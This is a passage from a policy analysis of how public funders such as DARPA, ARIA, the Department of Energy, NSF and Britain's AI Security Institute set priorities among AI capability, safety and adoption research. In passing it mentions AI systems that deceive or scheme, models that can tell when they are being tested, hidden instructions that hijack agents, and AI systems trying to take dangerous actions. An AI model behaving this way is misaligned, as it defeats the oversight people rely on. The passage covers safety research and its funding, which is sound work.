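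O'Brien and colleagues multiplied average importance by average tractability to get a "promise score" with a maximum of 25. Research on "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", which tries to predict what new abilities models will gain as they grow, ranked first with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second with 20.22, and tests for deception and scheming came third with 20.19. Most of the top ten involved evaluating dangerous capabilities, and traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom.

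The order at the top is fragile because only three people rated the winning area's importance and only four rated its tractability. If one of those four had rated it one point lower, its score would have been 5.00 × 4.00 = 20.00 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional and left out 29 areas that had too few ratings, but two of their fifteen "most promising" areas still fall below the minimum tractability of 4 they set for the list. The scores for overseeing AI agents (19.70) and detecting hidden capabilities (18.59) are firmer because they come from nine and sixteen people respectively.

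A higher average also doesn't mean a larger effect. Someone who is certain that an area would reduce risk significantly answers 5, while someone who thinks it would probably prevent a much greater disaster may answer 4. Tractability scores also depend on the budget. Controlling access to AI systems got 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A funder with up to £40 million and six years, such as EPSRC with its planned Fundamental AI Research Lab, might reasonably choose it anyway.

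One respondent worried that research on how abilities emerge, the winning area, could also advance dual-use capabilities, which serve harmful purposes as well as good ones, and that this could offset the gain in safety. A developer who can predict what a larger model will do has a better idea of which larger model to build. The worry did not lower the area's importance score. The average of exactly 5.00 means that all three raters chose the highest mark, so the worried respondent either was one of them or did not rate importance.

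A small correction for this spillover would have changed the ranking. Let d be the share of an area's safety benefit that the spillover cancels, so that the corrected score is

importance × tractability × (1 − d).

If the other areas had no such spillover, the top-ranked area would lose first place once d passed about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the true value of d, and tests for weapons-related abilities might have harmful spillovers of their own. But O'Brien and colleagues could have asked a third question, about who should get the money. At least one respondent proposed paying independent researchers and academic laboratories to work with the most advanced models. A ranking of subjects cannot express that preference.

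O'Brien and colleagues ran a single round, so the other raters never saw the worry. A Delphi panel would have handled it better, because in a second round the raters could have lowered their scores or explained why they disagreed, and either response would have been useful to a funder.

The ratings also call for caution because respondents may have favoured their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. The respondents were therefore well informed, but they were also being asked whether their own subject deserved $10 million. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how far people favoured their own work. The "gap maps" that the White House wants could help by showing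 where the existing grants are.

### How the Singapore Consensus was made

Experts can also write an agenda together. Singapore's government organised meetings on AI safety research in April 2025 and May 2026, and the participants produced a research agenda each time. For the 2026 agenda, the writers started from the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review backed by 29 governments, and recent lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a 14-person steering committee and all participants, revised it over several rounds of comments, and kept the points on which a wide range of researchers agreed.

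The participants knew who was speaking, unlike in a Delphi panel, and the process Bengio and colleagues describe involved no scores. The contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as officials from Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. Agreement among such rivals is good evidence that a topic matters. But the method will tend to leave out topics on which experts are split, and O'Brien and colleagues found the widest disagreement over ways of implementing safety mechanisms. Funders may have good reason to back some of these disputed topics.

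The 2025 edition divided the research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe harm could be, development covers methods for building safe systems, and control covers monitoring and intervention after release. The 2026 edition has a fourth, societal resilience, or preparing society for failures and misuse. Bengio and colleagues added it because incidents had grown and prevention alone was falling short. They mention, for example, that new models had abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. This example links a signal to a change in a research agenda, but not to a change in any budget.

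Besides open-weight models, the critical priorities are preventing and withstanding misuse, and finding ways to test and control AI systems that undermine oversight. Bengio and colleagues also list urgent research for seven policy areas. For cyber misuse, they want harder tests of AI systems' ability to carry out attacks and faster ways to repair software. For biological and chemical weapons, they want studies of how much a model helps an attacker, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that it is hard to restore. For AI agents, they want defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and tests that predict how reliable it will be in real use.

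On child safety, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues consider the science fairly mature. They think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited use of existing tools and safeguards that users can easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents of all kinds. A funder who takes this seriously might spend less on new safety research in a mature field like this and more on getting known safeguards into use, which would mean funding safety work the way it funds adoption.

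The Singapore Consensus goes no further in weighing the three goals. Bengio and colleagues don't rank the seven policy areas. They say that investment in capability still outpaces safety efforts and call for more public and private money, but they don't say how much more or what a government should cut to fund it. They treat adoption as something that benefits from safety research. An official choosing between research on software repair and a hospital's purchase of AI tools would find good reasons to fund the research but no discussion of the purchase.

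The need for agreement partly explains this. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies and countries compete on capability but can co-operate on much safety research, because no one gains when another's AI system causes a disaster. Rival developers can therefore agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, but they would be much less likely to sign a statement on how much money should go to making models more powerful.

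### Asking the public about a national plan

On 29 April 2025 NITRD, the office that co-ordinates US federal computing research, published a request for public comments on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked how to rewrite the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, last updated in 2023, to keep the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The new plan was to cover three to five years. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) contains 332 responses from the month that followed. The government promised to also consider the 10,068 responses to an earlier request, for the AI Action Plan.

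ITIF thought that the existing plan leaned too far towards preventing harm and wanted "unlocking AI" to become the guiding goal. Its example was Pingoo AI, a chatbot that the Veterans Health Administration was piloting to give health information to veterans with diabetes. The agency could find many techniques for making such a system more accurate, such as better document searches or filters for false statements, but little research on which of them matters most. ITIF wanted the federal government to fund that research, and also to fund the production of data where little exists, for example on rare diseases. This advice concerns adoption, but a safety programme could equally fund research on preventing false medical answers.

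CNAS advised agencies to prioritise research that informs policy, helps carry it out, lacks commercial incentives or supports the foundations of AI. It recommended high-risk projects on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability, and federal work on standards and benchmarks. ITIF and CNAS both wanted AI that government departments could use with confidence, but ITIF thought research aimed at use was missing, while CNAS thought a deeper understanding of the models was.

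MITRE (2025), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, called for work on all three goals. Its main proposal was a set of grand challenges, in which government, companies and universities would work together on large common problems. The challenges would apply AI in seven fields, including biotechnology, energy and the running of government, but only where private investment was unlikely to be enough. MITRE also proposed Federal Frontier Labs, which would train specialised models on government data and look for alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

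On safety, MITRE recommended research on AI assurance, a repeatable process for finding, ranking, testing and managing an AI system's risks throughout its life. It wanted a network of laboratories to do this sector by sector. It also suggested that national laboratories and federally funded research centres could start work on the grand challenges. MITRE runs several such centres, so it had an interest in that advice, as respondents to consultations often do.

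NITRD asked how the country could stay ahead, so respondents presented safety research as a way to do that. CNAS argued that poor interpretability slows adoption in the public sector, and MITRE argued that assurance would speed adoption. Neither had to say what safety research is worth if it brings no commercial or military advantage. The request also put no pressure on respondents to choose among priorities. In its summary, CNAS asks agencies to "expand, initiate, or sustain" investment, and ITIF wants a new emphasis but would keep all nine of the old plan's strategies.

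The effect of the advice is hard to trace. NSF's fiscal 2026 budget proposal cited the request to support spending on research infrastructure, but it quoted the government's question, not the public's answers. AIP noted that the AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, contained hints of the new research plan's priorities. The safety topics among those priorities are close to what CNAS had recommended, but with hundreds of responses, officials could have found support for almost any list.

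The new research plan does not seem to have been published, though the Action Plan, in AGORA's copy, called for OSTP to lead its publication. In June 2026 the 2023 plan was still the latest in NITRD's list of documents. Stan wrote in August of an AI plan that OSTP "still owes", which may well be the same one, and the Wilson Center's account of the Action Plan's first year does not mention a new research plan. The comments closed eighteen months ago, half the length of a three-year plan, and they describe AI as it was in the spring of 2025.

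### How well experts foresee AI progress

Horizon scans, surveys and consultations all rely on people's expectations about the future. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own, with what happened. The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of programming. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80 per cent reliability.

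| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
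| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

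Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he guessed that the pace would fall between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated exponential growth. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months, someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 14 per cent after another two and a half years. If the score instead keeps doubling every six months, it will pass 60 per cent after another two years.

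Some other forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. Forecasts for several other tests were also close, although the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, forecasters predicted only about half the combined revenue of the leading AI companies. Experts did fairly well on some tests up to a year ahead, and much worse on some longer-term questions. Todd notes that they were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

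A funder needs the longer forecasts. Two-year projects under UKRI's explainable-AI call will end in early 2029, three years after UKRI published the strategy behind the call. If a scanning panel had asked the 1,000 researchers about AI and unsolved mathematics in late 2024, the theme would have gone on the watch list, with an expected date thirty years away. Less than two years later, before a typical grant from that round would have finished, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

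Errors in this direction affect the three goals differently. They make research on controlling very capable models look less urgent than it is, because the models seem far off. They also lead funders to underestimate the risk that an AI tool will be out of date before an adoption grant built around it ends. Public capability research can suffer too, if a company reaches the same result first.

CNAS suggested a way to depend less on forecasts. It advised the government to fund research that anticipates rapid progress, because such research matters most if rapid progress happens. Suppose a safety project would be worth 10 units of benefit if AI advances quickly and 1 if it does not, and a rival adoption project would be worth 3 either way. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the safety project is the better choice when

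10p + 1 × (1 − p) > 3,

which means when p is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Officials need not know exactly how fast AI will advance, only whether the chance of rapid progress exceeds that figure. The result depends heavily on the 10, the 1 and the 3, however, and there is no scorecard for judgements of that kind. The White House also uses uncertainty about the future to justify leading in AI, so a supporter of capability research could fill in the same formula with different numbers.

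Repeating expert surveys often would also help. O'Brien and colleagues found that their results were going out of date within months, because new kinds of reasoning model had appeared since the survey closed, and they suggested a continuously updated version. That would need busy researchers to keep answering, and about nine in ten of those invited did not answer the first survey.

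## Missions and programme directors

Surveys and consultations give a funder a list of worthwhile subjects, but the people who draw up the list rarely have to drop anything. A funder can instead set a concrete goal and pay for whatever helps to reach it, which policy researchers call mission framing. Whoever sets the goal makes much of the choice between capability, safety and adoption. Some agencies also rely on a programme director, an official who can design a programme and pick its projects.

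### How a goal defines success

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has done most to popularise missions. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) she argued that the US government had paid for much of the risky early research behind products such as the iPhone. In *Mission Economy* (2021) she took the Apollo programme as a model for solving problems on Earth. Many economists think a government should fund research only where companies have too little reason to do it. Mazzucato also wants governments to choose a direction for innovation and to use grants, public purchasing and regulation to get companies to follow it.

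An official who held the usual view would stop funding AI safety research once companies did enough of it. An official who followed Mazzucato could keep funding it to steer the whole industry towards safety, but could just as well choose faster adoption as the goal. Mazzucato's theory gives much less guidance on choosing a goal than on pursuing one.

In a 2018 report for the European Commission, Mazzucato proposed that a mission should matter to many people, have a measurable target with a deadline, and be ambitious but realistic. It should also draw on several disciplines and industries and leave room for competing solutions. The EU later adopted five missions, on cancer, climate adaptation, oceans, soil and cities, but none on AI. The cities mission has the clearest target, 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030.

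Reviewing *Mission Economy* in the *Financial Times*, the economist John Kay thought Apollo was a poor guide to other problems. Apollo had a specific objective, scientists already understood the basic physics, and politicians were willing to pay for overruns. Richard Nelson had argued in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) that a country that can put people on the Moon may still fail to fix its inner cities, because people disagree about the aims and nobody is sure which remedies work.

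It is hard to set a dated target for AI safety, because researchers disagree about which dangers matter most and success often means that accidents don't happen. Targets for capability and adoption are easier to set, because an official can name a test score or a number of hospitals using AI. A funder that insists on measurable missions will therefore tend to favour those two goals, unless someone finds a concrete proxy for safety.

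The target also affects how a funder values a precaution. Suppose an AI system runs a laboratory's experiments and its mistakes spoil some of them. A check that catches every mistake raises output only if the share of laboratory time it takes is smaller than the share of experiments that mistakes would spoil. If the check takes 5 per cent of the time and mistakes would spoil 8 per cent of experiments, output rises from 92 to 95 per cent of the laboratory's maximum. If mistakes would spoil only 3 per cent, output falls from 97 to 95 per cent. A mission to raise scientific output would then count the check as a loss, even if it prevented an explosion.

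### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, wants to double the productivity and impact of American research. Darío Gil, the official in charge, told AIP that the department was doing this to get better science, not "because we're AI lovers".

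Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7.2 per cent a year, but it is unclear what has to grow, as the department does not seem to have published a measure of research productivity. If it counted papers, AI tools that write papers faster could help it reach the goal with few new discoveries. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists used a much more demanding measure, which compared the growth of the economy's efficiency with the number of researchers. They found that American research productivity had been falling by about 5 per cent a year since the 1930s. If that decline continued, productivity would fall to about 60 per cent of its present level in ten years, so doubling it would mean reaching more than three times the trend level.

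Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, and his science adviser another 30 days to review and expand the list. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, published in February 2026, lists 26, ranging from fusion power and critical minerals to nuclear weapons and water supply. Each entry describes a problem, how AI could help, why the department is suited to the work, and the benefit to the country. The format has no section for the cost or for what the department would do less of.

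Some entries include targets that an outsider could check. For nuclear power, the department wants to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. For the electricity grid, it wants decisions 20 to 100 times faster and cost and reliability at least 10 per cent better. Other entries, such as the challenge to unify physics "from quarks to the cosmos", have no comparable target.

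Most of the 26 challenges aim at adoption, since they apply AI to other fields, but the department also expects some of them to make AI itself more capable. It suggests that predicting the chaotic behaviour of particle beams could lead AI to develop new abilities in reasoning about time, and that physics data could support reasoning models "at unprecedented scale". One challenge, on data centres, aims directly at winning the AI race. Classifying the Genesis Mission as "AI for science" would therefore miss its expected contribution to capability.

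In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that 26 goals are too many and points out that the Manhattan Project had one. IFP found that the department had drawn most of the challenges from projects already under way at its national laboratories, and that the 21 priority areas in the call for proposals only partly matched the 26 challenges. It wants the department to choose a handful of measurable outcomes. It admits that this would be politically hard, because each laboratory works on different problems and members of Congress defend the laboratories in their own states. Including something for every laboratory avoids that fight, but it leaves the department without most of the choices a mission is supposed to force it to make.

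The budget makes the choice harder to see. Before the first project awards, IFP counted $320 million for a shared platform of computers, data and AI models, and about $294 million for a call for projects on the challenges. Most of this came from the department's ordinary budget. A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. For 2027, Trump requested $1.2 billion for a new office to support the mission and quantum computing, but the House had signalled that it would not provide the extra money. If the mission runs mainly on existing funds, some other energy research has presumably lost money, but the department does not seem to have published which.

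The Department of Energy opened the call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), on 17 March. Applicants had six weeks to propose a Phase I project and nine weeks to propose a larger Phase II project, which required laboratories, companies, and universities or other non-profits to work together. After a merit review, the department chose 278 projects in July, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy.

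Twelve Phase II projects worth $159 million followed on 8 October, an average of about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" where officials in July had mostly written of AI. The term usually means a system far better than people at almost everything. Here it covers a simulation of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and software for designing rugged microchips. These are ordinary AI-for-science projects, so the $159 million should not be counted as spending on an attempt to build superintelligence.

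AI safety is a minor part of the mission. None of the 26 challenges is about making AI itself safer, though the Department of Energy wants some of the tools to have safe properties. For example, it wants AI for nuclear reactors to be explainable, and for nuclear emergencies it wants systems that experts have attacked in tests and whose recommendations a person must approve. The executive order requires cybersecurity, protection of classified data and vetting of users. These rules protect the platform from outsiders but barely address how the AI running on it behaves. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the platform, its users, partnerships and scientific results, but is not required to cover accidents or near misses.

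The one exception inside the platform is a "Safety and Security" team in the consortium that builds the mission's AI models. A March 2026 presentation lists it along with a team called "AI Self Improvement" (Department of Energy, 2026). The presentation gives no budget for either, so it doesn't show whether the department funds safety in proportion to the risks it is taking on. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the mission as a chance to modernise oversight of research that could do harm as well as good, since AI and automated laboratories will speed up both harmful and beneficial research. The department could do this without adding a twenty-seventh challenge, by making such oversight a condition of using the platform.

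### AI Forge

AI Forge is the safety research programme that the White House called for in its AI Action Plan. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and NSF developed it with CAISI and announced it on 1 June 2026 in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Seven weeks later, the White House left the programme's subjects out of the research priorities for 2028, but AI Forge has continued.

The programme's agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* report on critical challenges, came out of a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies took part, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA does not mention academics among the participants, although universities will do the research.

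The participants agreed on 15 challenges, five each in AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA plans to update the list every six months. One challenge, on predicting how AI agents will perform in real use, already reflects the recent warning sign that some models can tell when they are being tested.

DARPA justifies public funding on grounds of additionality. Armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI that works when lives are at stake, fits with old equipment and passes strict certification, and DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. The argument is plausible for certification and old equipment but weaker for some of the other subjects. Companies that sell AI agents to banks, for example, also need to know why an agent failed after a long series of steps. The companies in the workshop had an interest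 in what went on the list, because universities may solve the shared problems on it at public expense. DARPA's *AI Forge* page advertises access to the country's best university researchers as a benefit to companies.

The national security argument also covers AI safety. DARPA wants to prepare for human control of future systems that are more capable than today's, and it wants tests for deception and ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. Safety researchers outside government share these concerns, and military commanders need reliable AI systems much as other users do.

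But the argument leaves out harms that do not affect the operator. None of the 15 challenges is devoted to unfair treatment, children's safety or job losses. Nor is any devoted to the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon, although tests for such abilities came near the top of O'Brien and colleagues' survey. DARPA also assumes that the armed forces will use AI, so researchers can ask how to make a system dependable but not whether AI is unsuitable for a task.

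DARPA's wording of the challenges settles some trade-offs in advance. In two of the five control challenges, DARPA asks for safeguards that work without degrading the mission. A method that halved an agent's worst failures but made it 5 per cent slower would not meet that description, even though it would probably be worth having. The most explicit trade-off concerns continual learning, in which a model goes on learning from new data while in use. An enemy could feed such a model false data, but DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, mainly because periodic retraining is often too slow. Few funders state a judgement between usefulness and safety so plainly, though DARPA does not estimate the benefits or the risks.

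A university that wants funding must first join a forum run by Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation. By August 2026, 129 institutions had joined, according to AI Forge. Riverside sends out the call and passes the entries to a governing council, which invites some teams to a pitch day and chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates the winners' contracts. Each project lasts twelve months and ends with a demonstration to the council. New calls should follow about every six months, and unsuccessful teams may apply again.

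Each university may submit only one entry per round, on one challenge. If it submits more, the council considers only the first that meets the rules. This limits the council's workload and gives a small university as many entries as Carnegie Mellon. It also means universities do much of the selection themselves. A vice-president may have to choose between an interpretability team and a robustness team, and nobody outside the university will see the decision or the reasons for it.

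In AI Forge's first round, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Access to computing and advanced models is additional, with no fixed limit. DARPA had earlier told universities to expect projects of between $750,000 and $3 million or more. It has not published a total for the programme, so AI Forge can't be compared with the $159 million that the Department of Energy gave to twelve Genesis projects in one day.

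The first awards do not seem to have been announced. The forum's site showed no active projects in August, and DARPA's programme page still listed no winners on 24 October, nine months after the workshop. Since a project lasts a year, the first results are unlikely before late 2027. By then DARPA should have revised the challenges at least twice.

AI Forge names its 13 government sponsors, 11 of which are defence or intelligence bodies, but does not name the members of its governing council. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, which excludes many researchers at American universities. However, the organisers expect teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence. A hospital or a foreign university could then use a method that the Pentagon paid for, so the benefits may spread well beyond the defence purposes that justify the funding.

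### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

DARPA, which calls its programme directors programme managers, made the role famous. It hires scientists and engineers for a few years at a time and lets them design a programme, choose teams and drop the ones that fail. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s, wrote a list of questions for judging a proposed programme, including what it is trying to do, who cares, what it will cost and how to check progress. The questions are useful, but an official can answer all of them for an interpretability programme without comparing it with a capability programme.

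Britain copied the model in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023. ARIA asks whether a programme could change what people think is possible, whether it could bring very large social and economic returns, and whether it is unlikely to happen without ARIA (a test of additionality). One of its first programme directors, David Dalrymple, designed Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million in funding.

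Dalrymple published his original thesis, the document in which a director sets out what a programme will try to prove, in early 2024. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings, such as energy grids, with mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's output against a formal description of what is safe. He hoped that if this worked, governments and companies would agree that powerful AI should be released only behind such a gatekeeper. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said in ARIA (2024) that people would benefit from AI only if they could verify and rely on its output. So safety was again partly a route to adoption, but Dalrymple also wanted to change how the world deploys AI.

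The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build the tools, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would try the results in practice. By April 2025 ARIA had chosen nine teams for the practical part (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). To award the £18 million, it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

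ARIA then cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he told a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose no winner. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could. They called Gur, who agreed.

Dalrymple's reason was that the leading models had improved faster than he expected, four or five times in a row. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive soon without ARIA's help. Public funders seldom apply the additionality test to a programme already under way, as he did. Events have supported him so far, since in September 2026 OpenAI's models wrote proofs that a computer can check, which is close to what the cancelled project would have taught a model to do.

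In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann confirms that ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools to widen that work and speed it up. Ammann had helped to run the programme from the start and had by then taken over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. She adds that the programme changed direction partly because international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time to matter. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, an aim that the Singapore Consensus also took up in May 2026.

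ARIA also changed the practical part of the programme, dropping the planned second round for physical systems such as energy grids and choosing cybersecurity as the main application, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple's plan had assumed that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved this. The existing teams could finish their projects, and a few might get more money. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that important software and hardware are secure. One aims to contain AI agents, and another to protect code used on millions of Android devices.

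There is some evidence that the approach can work. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme in which software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood repeated attacks by experts, even on a crewed helicopter. Its leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. But the effort of proving software correct used to grow very quickly with its size, and Ammann is betting that AI agents will remove that obstacle. A proof also rules out only the ways of failing covered by the description of safety it relies on. Ammann therefore funds social scientists to study who should decide which risks are acceptable.

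The change has made the programme harder to classify. In 2024 it was about keeping powerful AI within limits. Much of the new work uses AI to protect ordinary software from attackers, some of whom use AI themselves, so under a strict definition it might count as adoption. It could also advance capability. Dalrymple told ARIA that the leading AI companies could use the programme's open-source tools to train better models, and that those models' skill at proofs would make the tools more useful. He calls this a win for both sides. People who think safety researchers should avoid improving general performance would like it less, although the ability to prove its own code correct is a comparatively welcome improvement in an AI system.

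### One director or a council

The three programmes give different people the power to choose, and they allow second thoughts at different times.

| | Genesis Mission | AI Forge | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | The president and the energy secretary | Companies and security agencies, by consensus | A programme director |
| Who picks the projects | The Department of Energy, after merit review | A governing council, after a pitch day | ARIA, led by the director |
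| When the goals can change | Yearly review of the challenges | Every six months | Whenever the director persuades ARIA's leaders |
| Published reason for a change | None so far | None so far | Interview, revised thesis and web page |

The case for a council rests on averaging. Suppose each person's estimate of a project's value is wrong by a typical amount σ. If nine people make independent errors, the typical error of their average is σ/√9, a third as large. But people in one field read the same papers and share the same assumptions. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of n people is

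σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the council's typical error is about 0.75σ, only a quarter smaller than one person's. Averaging would barely reduce a shared mistake, such as underestimating the speed of AI progress.

A single director can act on an unpopular view. More than a dozen of the theory teams in ARIA's *Funded projects* work on subjects such as category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and two of the team leaders are independent researchers. A council of companies and defence officials would probably not have funded these projects. That may be a point in ARIA's favour, since a funder that makes the same choices as everyone else adds little. But relying on one director's judgement can also lead a public body to spend millions on that person's mistake, and it will take years to find out whether these projects were a good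 choice.

Discretion lets funders act quickly, at least when stopping things. ARIA's leaders ended an £18 million competition after two conversations, while AI Forge needed about five months to turn a workshop into a published agenda. Part of that difference comes from the task, because cancelling is easier than agreeing on 15 challenges, and ARIA took until May 2026 to publish the thesis that replaced the old one. The sudden cancellation also hurt applicants, who were close to finishing their proposals. ARIA still gives itself this freedom. Its current cybersecurity call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page warns that the agency may make no awards in a given round.

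Companies have more influence over a consensus programme than over a director, but a director is easier to hold responsible. Anyone who thinks ARIA was wrong to give up on energy grids knows who made that decision and why, which nobody knows about a subject that dropped out during the AI Forge workshop. However, Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public depends on what the agency chooses to publish. ARIA did publish an account of the phone call, though no law required it.

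Ammann also publishes the uncertainties that could cause the programme to fail. She does not know how much AI will help with proofs, or whether she can safely assume that the leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. She is undecided about opening another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. By then she will have to judge whether companies are already doing the work, as Dalrymple did in 2025, but she will have much less money left to reallocate.

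## Money reserved for safety research

DARPA's AI Forge and ARIA's Safeguarded AI both set money aside for safety, but AI Forge ties it to defence and Safeguarded AI ties it to a director's theory of what will work. A funder can also ring-fence money for safety research in general, so that capability and adoption projects cannot compete for it. This usually means a separate call for proposals with its own budget, criteria and reviewers.

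### What a separate call changes

In an open competition, a safety proposal competes with proposals from all of computer science. Reviewers may mark it down a little because the field is young, or because a prevented accident is hard to show at the end of a grant. Even a small handicap matters when money is short. Suppose reviewers' scores follow a bell curve and the funder can afford the top 20 per cent. If reviewers mark safety proposals down by half a standard deviation, and those proposals are otherwise as good as the rest, only about 9 per cent of them will win. In a reserved call, every proposal has the same handicap, so it doesn't affect which ones win.

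The price is that the funder loses the comparison. If it has a total budget B and reserves R for safety, the reserve is the right size when

v_s(R) = v_o(B − R),

where v_s is the value of the last pound spent on safety and v_o is the value of the last pound spent on everything else. If the left side is larger, the funder should reserve more. But different reviewers mark the two sets of proposals against different criteria, so a score of 8 in one call has no fixed meaning in the other. A reserved call also needs its own staff and reviewers, and if few good proposals arrive, the funder has to back weak ones or hand the money back.

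### NSF and Open Philanthropy

In February 2023 NSF opened a $20 million call with two private partners, Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures (the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money). *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited research on any system with machine-learning parts, including those used in health care, finance and criminal justice. NSF says the programme builds on the partners' joint goals, which leaves it unclear who first suggested it.

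NSF planned to spend $10 million a year for two years. Each year it would fund up to five smaller projects of at most $800,000 each and up to four larger ones of at most $1.5 million each. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the assumptions about its surroundings that safety depended on, and say how they would test it. Teams on the larger projects also had to experiment on a real system. NSF returned any proposal that lacked a required section without review.

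NSF asked reviewers to consider these questions alongside its usual criteria of intellectual merit and broader impacts. In October 2023 it announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that they went to 11 projects. The second and last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. AI Forge is the closest thing to a successor.

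### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute has run a larger competition, the Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. It funds research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and on how to design systems that do not try. The institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed universities, non-profits and companies to apply, typically for £50,000 to £1 million.

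Applicants first sent a short outline, with no more than 500 words on the problem and their solution. The institute marked it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with an expert, called a research sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors judged the final version. Working with a sponsor helps people who know their own subject but are new to alignment, and the institute said it wanted such applicants.

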